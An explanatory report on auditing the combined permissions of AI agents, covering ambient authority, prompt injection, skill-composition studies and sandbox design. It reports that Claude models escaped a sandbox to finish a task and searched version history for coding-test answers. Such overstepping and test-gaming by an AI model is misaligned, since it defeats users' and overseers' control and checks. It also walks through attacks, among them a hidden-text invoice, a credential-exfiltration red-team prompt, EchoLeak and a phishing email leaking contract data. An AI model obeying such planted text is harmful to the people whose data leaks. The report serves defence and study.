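# Auditing the combined permissions of AI agents with shell, browser and file access

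## What does it mean to give an assistant shell, browser and file access?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a task. A tool is an operation that the program makes available to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise them and save the result as a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves emails and writes the file to disk.

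A permission is a right to perform a kind of action on a resource, and an agent gets it through a setting, an approval or a credential. The three permissions that matter most on a personal computer are shell access, which lets the agent run text commands, browser access, which lets it load and operate web pages, and file access, which lets it read and write files on the disk.

In an invented case, which this report calls the example setup, the owner of a personal laptop asks an assistant to collect the month's receipts and fill in an expenses form. The assistant has a shell under the owner's account, a browser profile signed in to webmail, and read and write access to the home folder. A small program on the laptop also gives it access to the owner's calendar. All of this access has some use for the task, since receipts arrive by email, collect in the downloads folder and relate to trips on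 the calendar. But the home folder also holds a credential file for a cloud service, which has nothing to do with expenses.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose the assistant needs a list of the PDF files in the downloads folder. The model cannot read the folder directly. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers building on Claude, the model only outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The agent program extracts the arguments, checks whether the call is allowed, and has a process run it. The output then returns to the conversation as text, and the model either makes another request or stops.

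The process can run on a machine other than the user's. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where a command can't reach the laptop's home folder. The developer's program runs shell commands, edits files and controls the browser, and in the example setup it does this on the laptop.

The check can take several forms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write permission rules that match a tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. It tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If an ask rule matches, the user sees an approval prompt, a question they must answer before the agent takes a particular action, such as whether it may move all PDF files from the downloads folder to a receipts folder.

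Checking a shell tool call falls far short of "complete mediation", which Saltzer and Schroeder called for in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and which requires a system to check every access to every object. The agent program checks one line of text, but the process started by that line may open hundreds of files. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise warn that enforcement at the level of tool calls can leave gaps.

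### What the permissions reach, and why

File access to a home folder covers documents, photographs and downloads, as well as files the owner rarely sees, such as credentials and other programs' settings. What browser access allows depends on the profile, the stored data that keeps a browser signed in to websites. An assistant using the owner's profile is signed in to the owner's webmail and can read and send mail as the owner. Shell access is the broadest of the three. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an assistant that can help with anything a person can do from the command line, which includes installing software and contacting other computers.

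The shell reaches this far because of the account it runs under. When one program starts another, the operating system ordinarily runs the new process under the same account and uses that account to decide what the process may access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain that systems built on access control lists, which record who may use each resource, in practice treat all processes of a user account as one party. The assistant's shell can open the cloud credential file because it runs under the owner's account, which is on the file's list.

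A program's ambient authority is the set of rights it holds merely because of its account, whether or not the task needs them. Miller and colleagues give the example of the Unix function that opens a file, where the calling program names the file but doesn't choose a credential to present. The assistant's ability to read the cloud credentials is also ambient authority, and it may exist without anyone having decided to grant it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every internal component, from the parser to the extension loader, shares those privileges, so no boundary inside the agent would contain a fault in one of them.

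An audit can therefore distinguish three sets of permissions. Declared permissions are those listed in the agent's settings and manifests, which in the example setup cover the shell, browser, home folder and calendar. Effective permissions are what the agent can actually do, including through inherited credentials and combinations of tools. In the example, they include whatever the cloud credential unlocks. Exercised permissions are the effective permissions that the agent has used, according to the logs, perhaps on forty PDF files and one web form. The cloud account doesn't appear in the settings, or in the logs for a month in which the agent didn't use it.

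The usual remedy for excess authority is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. For the expenses task, that might mean reading the downloads folder and the messages with receipts, and writing to one form. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. An ordinary application has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. The principle is harder to apply to an agent, because the user's instructions set its purpose and may change it at any time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a service for software projects. The agent needs access to that issue's page and comment box and nothing else in the user's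 session, but nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known way that ambient authority goes wrong. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

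Hardy could not blame any line of the compiler's code. The program had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who invoked it, and could not specify which one a given write should use. Screening file names would not have helped much, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

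His solution was the capability. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it; the term doesn't refer to an AI model's skill. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file. A file picker can work similarly, by giving a program access to the receipt the user chose but not to the folder that contains it.

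The assistant in the example setup is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the owner's rights and reads text from people who have none. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the assistant can open the cloud credential file, and a stranger who can't might send a PDF invoice with a line in white type that asks for the file to be sent to some web address.

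Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, whereas a model receives the owner's request and the stranger's invoice as text in a single conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that current agents make it hard to assess where an instruction came from. They add that an agent cannot ignore every instruction from outside, because a tool's documentation also comes from outside and has to influence what the agent does.

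Extensions bring in more text, and more code with it:

- An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The calendar program in the example setup is one. A local server of this type runs as a process on the laptop, ordinarily with all the rights of the owner's account and not just access to a calendar.
- A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that extends an agent. One might explain how to complete a particular employer's expenses form.
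- A hook is a command the agent program runs automatically at a set event, for example a backup of the receipts folder at the start of each session.

Hooks deserve special attention in an audit because they run without any request from the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in which a downloaded code project could include a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to ask first.

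### Three sources of harm

Harm can begin with the user or the model as well as with an outsider using prompt injection, and Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents by these three sources. A careless or malicious user may have the agent run a destructive command copied from a forum. The model may make a mistake, or it may overreach by doing something the user didn't ask for. In the example setup, it might delete receipts that it mistakes for duplicates, or submit a form that the owner only wanted filled in. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It also expects this risk to change, because more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. An outside attacker may act through a web page, a file or a tool, or attack the agent's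 software directly.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps was to read a cloud credential file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the user had submitted the attacker's instructions as their own request, a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

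### Instructions and enforced limits

Instructing the model to "ask before deleting anything" makes an unannounced deletion less likely, but does not block one if the model attempts it. When a session grows too long, Claude Code also replaces the earlier part with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that instructions given only in conversation may be lost. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. Attackers can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

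Limits enforced by software do not depend on how the model interprets a text. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a process can read, write and contact. In a suitable sandbox, the assistant's shell could access the downloads and receipts folders but no credential file. Egress control limits the network destinations or services to which data can be sent, for example by allowing only the expenses website. Anthropic reasons that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. Sandboxes differ in what they cover, and Claude Code's applies to shell commands but not to every tool.

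Approval prompts are a mixed case, since software enforces the pause and a person decides whether to proceed. Claude Code originally asked before every write, shell command and network access. As of late 2026, it starts interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions and most run without asking the user. Anthropic reported earlier in the year that this classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions. The check still runs outside the model that proposed the action, but it is again probabilistic, and Anthropic presents it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for the sandbox.

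### Products in late 2026

Coding agents such as Claude Code work in a developer's terminal or editor. OpenClaw is the best-known local agent for general use. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released as Clawdbot in November 2025; it took its present name in January 2026. Users message it through services such as WhatsApp, and it acts on their computers. By late April, it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars, which reflect interest more than use, and investigators had identified 1,184 malicious skills in its marketplace. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after it.

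As of August 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* calls the default settings conservative. On a regular installation, the agent's gateway, the process that receives messages, accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. These defaults control who can message the agent, but not what it can access afterwards. OpenClaw also assumes that each gateway serves either a team whose members trust each other or a single operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs an agent for others.

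Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, starts with narrower permissions. The user selects a workspace folder, and code runs in a virtual machine that cannot access the rest of the home folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a session token that can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. But Anthropic has moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and treats them like any other software that a user installs. In the example setup, code in the virtual machine could not open the cloud credential file unless the owner had put it in the workspace, but the calendar server could, because it runs under the owner's account.

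## Why do the three permissions together allow more than each one alone?

The three permissions together allow more than each one alone because an agent can use the result of one action as the input to the next. After reading a file, for example, it can put the text into an email, a web form or a command. Settings list each permission separately, so they don't show what a sequence of permitted actions can achieve.

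### The closure of a permission set

A graph can model how the permissions combine. It starts with what the agent already holds, such as access to a folder or a signed-in mailbox. Each permission is an edge, an arrow from something the agent holds to something it can obtain. The agent's effective permissions are everything it can reach from its starting holdings along these edges in any number of steps, which is called the closure of the starting set. An auditor can compute the closure by adding whatever the current holdings make obtainable and repeating until a full pass adds nothing new.

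Some steps need two things at once. Sending commands to a cloud service, for example, requires both a program that can contact the service and a credential that the service accepts. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents such steps as hyperedges, each of which starts from several items and applies only when the agent has all of them.

Because of these joint steps, permissions that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Let A and B be two sets of permissions, with closures cl(A) and cl(B). Adding permissions never removes anything from a closure, so cl(A ∪ B) contains everything in cl(A) and cl(B). It contains more whenever a hyperedge takes one item from cl(A) and another from cl(B) and leads to something in neither. Spera proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together, but the proof does not show how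 often this happens. Spera also found joint requirements in 42.6% of a set of recorded multi-tool tasks, though that figure describes ordinary tool use, not harm.

### The example setup, pair by pair

The shell in the example setup runs under the owner's account, so it can do some of what the other two permissions allow. To see what each permission adds, suppose at first that the shell can start programs and contact the network but cannot open the home folder. The file tool can only read and write files in that folder, which also holds the agent's settings, and the browser can only operate web pages.

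| Permissions | How the steps connect | New effect |
|---|---|---|
| Files and browser | The agent reads a tax return and pastes its text into a webmail message | Disclosure of private files |
| Files and shell | The agent reads the cloud credential and passes it to the cloud provider's command-line program | Use of a found credential |
| Browser and shell | The agent copies a command from a web page and runs it | Execution of a stranger's code |
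| All three | The agent copies a command from a web page into its settings as a hook, which runs at the start of every later session | A lasting change to the agent's own settings, chosen by a stranger |

An agent with only file and shell access could still write a hook by mistake or by overreaching. Browser access lets an outsider choose what the hook does, and the hook remains after the session ends.

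By using each kind of access to gain more, the agent can reach further than the table shows. For example, the cloud credential may open a storage area with a database backup, and the backup may contain passwords that open other accounts. The owner cannot trace these steps from the laptop's settings because they depend on what the cloud account contains.

The real shell has none of the limits assumed above, so it can disclose files and use the credential without the file tool or the browser. Turning off the file tool in the settings would hardly change the closure. The browser still adds access to the accounts the owner is signed in to, and the calendar server adds text from anyone who can send the owner an invitation.

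### The lethal trifecta

Computing a full closure is rarely practical, but a short rule covers one important part of it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can then make the agent send the private data out. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

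The trifecta is a property of the whole system, so it can't be found by counting tools. Willison's example of a single tool with all three parts is GitHub's MCP server. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish the private code in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Webmail is similar because the owner's messages are private, strangers can send messages to the same inbox, and the assistant can send replies.

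Channels that can send data out are also easy to overlook. A request for an image can carry stolen text in the image's address. This happened in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security group Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. According to slavadubrov's *AI Agent Security in 2026*, the attacker's email read like a note to a person and passed Microsoft's filter. Copilot later retrieved the email while looking for context and put sensitive data into the address of an image. A Microsoft service then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The system ordinarily performed all of these operations.

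Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed most of the cases he had collected, usually by closing the outward channel. When a user combines tools from several sources, no vendor is in a position to fix the combination. Nobody designed the mix of webmail, shell and calendar server on the owner's laptop, and only the owner is likely to review it.

The trifecta does not cover harm that involves no disclosure, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in November in *New prompt injection papers*. In July 2025, an attacker slipped an instruction to wipe the computer and delete cloud resources into a release of Amazon's Q Developer extension. Slavadubrov reports that a syntax error kept it from running on roughly 950,000 installations. Such an attack needs untrusted text and the ability to delete, but no outward channel for stolen data. The hook in the last row of the table could also do damage without sending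 anything.

Meta AI's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses part of this gap by limiting an agent to at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three, like the assistant in the example setup, should work only under supervision, such as human approval. But the rule permits an agent that reads strangers' documents and can delete the owner's receipts, if nobody counts the receipts as sensitive. Willison praises the rule but urges great caution about any change of state that untrustworthy input can trigger, which involves only two of the properties.

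Neither rule covers the user's own mistakes or the model's overreach, which need no attacker.

### How often harmless-looking skills combine badly

Researchers can use skills to measure composition, because public registries hold thousands of them and generally review each one separately. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Their scanner searched each skill's code and description for signs of eight kinds of access, which the paper calls capabilities, using the term more loosely than Hardy does. It then compared each skill with ten forbidden combinations.

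Of the skills, 869 matched a combination on their own. The remaining 651 form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together matched a combination that neither matched alone. For each of the ten combinations, the table lists the number of flagged pairs and the result of a later audit of 20 hits. A pair can match several combinations. Environment variables are values that a process inherits from the program that started it, often including access keys.

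| Combination | Kinds of access required | Pairs flagged | Real risks among 20 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, send to network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment variables, send to network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | use credentials, send to network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | use credentials, read files, send to network | 6,996 | 5 |
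| System reconnaissance | read system information, send to network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | read environment variables, start processes | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start processes | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper (fetches and runs a program) | send to network, write files, start processes | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | use credentials, send to network, start processes | 779 | 2 |
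| Reverse shell (remote control from outside) | accept connections, start processes | 56 | 1 |

This table's version of the trifecta omits untrusted content, which depends on what the agent reads rather than on its skills.

In the audit, two language models labeled each hit and a person made the final decision. After weighting by how often each combination occurred, 18.2% of the hits were real risks (95% interval: 11.3% to 27.4%). Most of the rest were scanner errors. For example, the scanner could treat a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as a sign of access to credentials. The corrected rate still implies about 14,400 risky matches in one registry, and reviewing skills one at a time would find none of them. But that rate depends on the judgment of one auditor, who saw the models' labels before deciding.

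When Wang and colleagues removed the detector for sending data to the network, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%. Most of the flagged combinations therefore depend on sending data out, which egress control restricts.

They propose a check at installation that blocks a new skill or issues a warning if the skill would complete a forbidden combination. The check compares the combinations before and after installation, so it reacts only to new ones. In the example setup, the shell already supplies all eight kinds of access and completes all ten combinations. If the check counted the shell, it would not block or warn about any further skill.

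A shared list of permissions also doesn't show that data can pass from one skill to another. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, built a graph that includes this requirement. An edge runs from the output of one skill to the input of another only if four conditions hold:

- The second skill accepts the type of data that the first produces.
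- The agent can see the output.
- The agent can supply the input.
- The files of both skills contain evidence for these claims.

The program then searches for paths from private or untrusted data to a dangerous operation, such as sending data out or running a command. It replays each path with a marker in place of the data, and a language model judges whether a plausible task could connect the steps.

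Li and colleagues applied this to 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and confirmed 612 dangerous chains. They then attacked every chain in an isolated network, using three agent programs with three models each. The attacker controlled only outside content, such as a web page or an email, and had at most two attempts per combination. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked.

A separate scanner from Cisco, which examines skills one at a time, had labelled every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It had labelled at least one skill unsafe in 522 chains, and its labels were missing or incomplete for the other six. A user who installed only skills it had labelled safe would therefore have avoided most of the chains, but the scanner could not have identified which skills were dangerous together.

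One of their demonstrations resembles the expenses task. An agent had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. The inbox contained a message from the finance director with contract amounts. It also contained a phishing message that asked for audit-related emails and named the sending skill. The user wrote, "Help me check my emails, and handle what's needed." The agent read both messages and sent the contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker.

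Skills can also pass judgements to one another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which one skill produced advice or a finding, such as a remark that a request appeared to be documented, and the agent then had to decide whether to give approval. The advice contained no instruction, yet the share of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. A graph that records only files, credentials and messages would miss this effect.

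### One wrong policy among many

Some systems try to limit what combined permissions allow by attaching to each piece of data a list of places it may go. In ChainCaps, a summary of two documents may go only where both documents may go, so combining data never widens its permitted destinations. ChainCaps takes the original lists from manifests, which are files that declare what each tool may read and where its output may go. If a manifest wrongly allows data from a confidential source to go to the internet, ChainCaps will allow it too.

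Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, works out how such mistakes add up. Suppose a catalogue of tools has M policies, each wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent. All the policies are right with probability (1 − e)^M, so at least one is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e)^M.

For e = 1% and M = 93, the chance that at least one policy is wrong is 1 − 0.99^93, or about 61%. Yet in a test that attacked each source once, the policies would block 99% of attacks on average. Lowering the 61% to 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one policy in 1,800.

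In Karunanithi's test on real tools, 15 language models (12 small local ones and three leading commercial ones) wrote manifests for 114 tools from four MCP servers. Of these tools, 93 returned data that should have stayed with the user or the organisation. Judged against expert-written rules, the models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 catalogues had at least one open path to the internet. When the prompt also included the organisation's policy, six still did.

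At the measured error rate of 11%, independent errors would have left nearly every catalogue open. Fewer were open because the errors clustered by author. With the policy in the prompt, two of the local models made 155 of the 175 errors, while the three commercial models together made one error in 279 decisions. That error still left a catalogue open, although the model that made it blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

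Correlation between errors reduces the number of independent decisions in the formula. If one decision governs all 93 policies, the chance of an open catalogue falls from 61% to 1%. With five independent decisions, it is about 5%. Karunanithi estimated the correlation from a separate set of manifests by the same models and applied it to a simulated catalogue of 200 tools with 60 confidential sources and an error rate of 8%. The 60 policies behaved like about five independent decisions, and the chance of an open path was 35% instead of 99%. But correlation also made failures larger, with an average of 13.7 exposed sources in an open catalogue, compared with 4.8 when errors were independent.

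On a personal laptop, one person usually writes all the rules, so the rules are likely to share the same errors. An owner who has forgotten about the cloud credential file will probably leave it out of every rule.

An open catalogue means at least one forbidden path exists. Karunanithi did not estimate how often an agent would take such a path or assess whether an attacker could find one.

### Does reachability overstate the risk?

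A critic can object that all of these methods count paths an agent will never take, including some that cannot carry data. The audit by Wang and colleagues supports this objection, since about four in five of the scanner's hits were not real risks. Li and colleagues also found that, among 1,062 popular skills, only 1.48% of the connections that data types allowed met the other conditions of their method. They then sampled candidates from two simpler methods, which matched risk labels or data types. With one of the models, attacks on these candidates succeeded in 16.5% and 18.2% of trials, compared with 85.6% for attacks on Li and colleagues' own 612 chains. The comparison is inexact because the 612 chains came from the full collection of skills, but the gap is large.

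Crude maps include paths that cannot carry data, and better evidence about each edge removes many of them. Other paths work but are seldom taken. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model build a graph linking tools when the effect of one meets a precondition of the next, across 914 tools in 30 simulated services. They turned paths from the graph into 250 scenarios, each with an innocent request from the user. Harm followed in 7.6% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.6% for GLM-5.2, with an average of 19.2% across four models. Most runs ended without harm, even though the researchers had designed the scenarios to produce it.

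Whether an agent uses the access its permissions give it depends largely on the model and the request. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked agents to download and run a program, using three pairs of skills. The skills in each pair together made this possible. In nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused, while Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the ninth. In a control with six models from other companies, installing such a pair did not make the models more willing. They complied in 11 of 18 trials with the pair and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed, the highest rate in the control.

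Xie and colleagues separate the two factors by defining the risk of a path as a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given context and q is the probability of harm if it does. The closure only identifies paths for which a could be above zero. The objection is right that such a list does not predict incidents, and an audit would mislead readers if it reported the number of reachable paths as a level of risk.

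But a depends on the context, and an attacker can supply part of the context. A path that the assistant would take in one of 10,000 ordinary sessions becomes a serious risk if a stranger can write an invoice that makes the assistant take it half the time. An average over all paths can therefore greatly understate the risk. Defences that reduce a have also performed poorly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that Willison summarises, 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and a competition with 500 human participants defeated all 12.

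Graphs and tests can also understate the risk. Wang and colleagues examined only pairs of skills. Li and colleagues did not follow data that passes through shared files or environment variables, and in the example setup, every program the assistant starts shares the home folder. In Karunanithi's simulated catalogues of 200 tools, under one realistic mix of errors, a test of web requests alone found an open path in 30% of cases, while a test that also covered email and file outputs found one in 99%.

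Reachability is most useful for deciding what to remove. After their agent leaked the contract amounts, Li and colleagues uninstalled its email-sending skill and repeated the experiment with the same request and phishing message. The agent refused to send the data, and the attack failed.

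## What does a sandbox limit, and what does it leave open?

Uninstalling a skill can stop an attack, but the user also loses the skill's useful functions. A sandbox is less drastic because the assistant keeps its shell, with restrictions on what the shell's commands can read, write and contact. But these restrictions apply only to processes inside the sandbox, and those processes still need access to some files, and often some network destinations, to do useful work.

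### How the operating system enforces a limit

A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel checks the request against the rights of the process. Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on this check. The operating system starts each command with reduced rights, and every process the command starts inherits them.

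Suppose the assistant runs a script that converts receipts to PDF. The script starts a conversion program, and a malicious receipt makes that program try to write outside the permitted folders. The conversion program was not in the model's command, and the agent program never checked it. But the conversion program inherited the script's limits, so the kernel blocks the write and returns an error. It blocks forbidden reads and connections the same way.

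The agent program checks a tool call but not what the resulting process does. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI red team (specialists who attack systems to test them), attackers often exploit this gap by calling a restricted tool through an approved one. Operating system limits apply to both tools.

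When a sandbox blocks a command, the error goes back to the model as text, and the model can request an exception. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex needs the user's approval to go beyond them. If the user agrees, the command runs with more access. The protection a sandbox provides therefore depends partly on which exceptions the user grants.

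### Five ways to build the boundary

Codex and Claude Code confine commands on the user's own system, while other products run the commands in a separate container or virtual machine.

| Mechanism | How it confines a command | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | The macOS kernel checks the command's operations against a profile of permitted ones | Codex and Claude Code on Macs | The command shares the Mac's kernel |
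| Bubblewrap with seccomp | Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of files and network, and seccomp filters its requests to the kernel | Codex on Linux | Some systems restrict the kernel features it needs |
| Accounts, restricted tokens and access lists | Windows runs the command under a separate account and checks each write twice | Codex on Windows | Setup needs administrator rights |
| gVisor container | A substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles the command's requests | Code execution in Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai | The command cannot reach the user's own files |
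| Virtual machine | The command runs on a separate kernel, and a hypervisor keeps that kernel apart from the host, the user's actual computer | Claude Cowork | It takes longer to start and lacks the user's installed programs |

With Seatbelt, bubblewrap and the Windows design, the command still runs on the laptop's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the command bypass all of their rules. NVIDIA therefore recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel where possible.

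A sandbox can take a lot of work to build when the operating system has no suitable one, as the Windows version shows. Wiesen's team considered three existing mechanisms. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an application whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start almost any program. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's files and tools, and Windows Home editions don't include it. Integrity labels, which mark files and processes as more or less trusted, would have opened the user's project to every low-trust process on the computer.

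The team then built its own sandbox from Windows access controls. Windows gives every account and group an identifier, and every process carries a token that lists the identifiers it acts under. OpenAI created an identifier that belongs to no real user and added it to the access list of the workspace, the folder where Codex works. Commands run under a "write-restricted" token, so Windows allows a write only if the account has permission and at least one identifier on a special list in the token does too. Outside the workspace, the second check normally fails.

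But that list also includes Everyone, a group that covers all accounts, so a folder that anyone can write to would seem to pass both checks. OpenAI said the main limitation of an earlier, experimental Windows sandbox was writes to such folders.

Network access was harder to control. The first prototype set environment variables that sent ordinary programs' traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore the variables and connect anyway. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The Windows firewall could enforce a block, but its rules could target an account and not a restricted token. So Codex now creates two local accounts, uses the firewall to cut one off from the network, and runs commands under one or the other.

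By default, Windows stops one user from reading another user's profile folder, so the new accounts would have kept commands out of much of the Codex user's private data without extra work. OpenAI deliberately restored that access because it wanted Codex commands to be able to read whatever that user can read.

None of these mechanisms helps if the sandbox isn't running. If Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen rules on a Mac, Codex refuses to run the command. GitLab's agents on customers' build machines run without the sandbox if it cannot start, and the log shows a warning, although since version 19.6 administrators have been able to make such runs fail instead. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it works only inside the Linux subsystem, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. With GitLab or Claude Code, an owner who reads only the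 list of allowed folders and domains may be reading rules that have no effect.

### The defaults in Codex and their costs

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the reasoning behind the built-in workspace profile, a named set of file and network rules. The profile has four main parts, each with a drawback.

Commands can write inside the workspace, so Codex can edit a project without asking about every change, but this leaves everything in the workspace exposed. If the owner in the example setup made the receipts folder the workspace, the sandbox would not prevent the assistant from overwriting or deleting the receipts.

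Two folders inside the workspace are read-only. The .git folder contains a project's version history and any Git hooks, which are commands that the version-control program Git runs when certain events occur. The .codex folder contains the agent's own settings. Protecting these folders prevents the kind of lasting change described earlier, in which an agent copies a stranger's command into its settings. It also interferes with legitimate work, because recording a new version of a project writes to the .git folder and so needs an exception.

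Commands can read most of the disk because compilers and other developer tools rely on libraries and settings outside the project. OpenAI expects many ordinary workflows would break without them. However, commands may also be able to read files with access keys. In the example setup, a shell command could open the cloud credential file.

Commands have no network access. This stops them from directly uploading data, including anything they have read, but also from downloading software that a project needs.

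Broad read access is tolerable largely because the network is off. If the owner turns the network on to install a program, the same command can read the credential file and send it to an outside server. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the reference for these profiles, says that a profile with network access can reach any public destination by default and that most profiles should also list permitted domains.

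The profile also governs only commands that run on the user's machine. Codex's browser, MCP servers and connections to online services have separate controls. Suppose the assistant in the example setup had the workspace profile for its shell and an unrestricted browser. It could run a command that reads the credential file and returns the contents to the conversation, then use the browser to paste them into a webmail message. The credentials could leave the machine this way even though the sandbox blocked every connection from the shell.

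An owner can remove the first step with a stricter profile that denies reads outside the workspace and the few system folders that common tools need. This should cause few problems for a task such as collecting receipts, which doesn't need a compiler. Rules can also deny individual files, by exact path or by pattern. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep it looks. A credential file below that depth could stay readable, so an exact path is safer when the owner knows where the file is.

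### A harmful change that breaks no rule

OpenAI gives an example of harm that its default profile permits. An agent could add malicious code to a project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter that many projects keep in a folder called node_modules. The sandbox allows the change because the folder is in the workspace, and the change may not appear in Git's list of modified files because Git often ignores the folder. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the malicious code. The editor is outside the sandbox, so the code has all the user's rights.

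The sandbox enforces every rule in this example. The harm comes from a second program, the editor, which trusts a file that the confined program can write. In the terms used earlier, the sandbox removes edges that start from the agent's own commands, but the editor adds one from a file in the workspace to code that runs under the user's full account. A list of the agent's permissions would omit this edge because it comes from a setting in the editor.

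The same problem can arise with any workspace file that something outside the sandbox later executes. OpenAI warns in its documentation about changes to scripts, build steps, shell startup files and shared folders. Making node_modules read-only would prevent the change in the example, but Codex could not then install or update packages there. NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. The altered program would then run with the sandbox's permissions, but the user would also have to do all editing under those limits.

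OpenAI instead relies on training to make the model use its access as the user intends. This is a weaker assurance because it depends on the model's behaviour, and the sandbox was supposed to reduce that dependence. But it may be the only assurance available for files that the agent must be able to change and other programs must be able to run.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Developers can usually judge a shell command in an approval prompt, but the office workers who use Claude Cowork often can't. Anthropic concluded that these users need a fixed boundary that does not depend on their judgement, so it chose a stronger one for Cowork.

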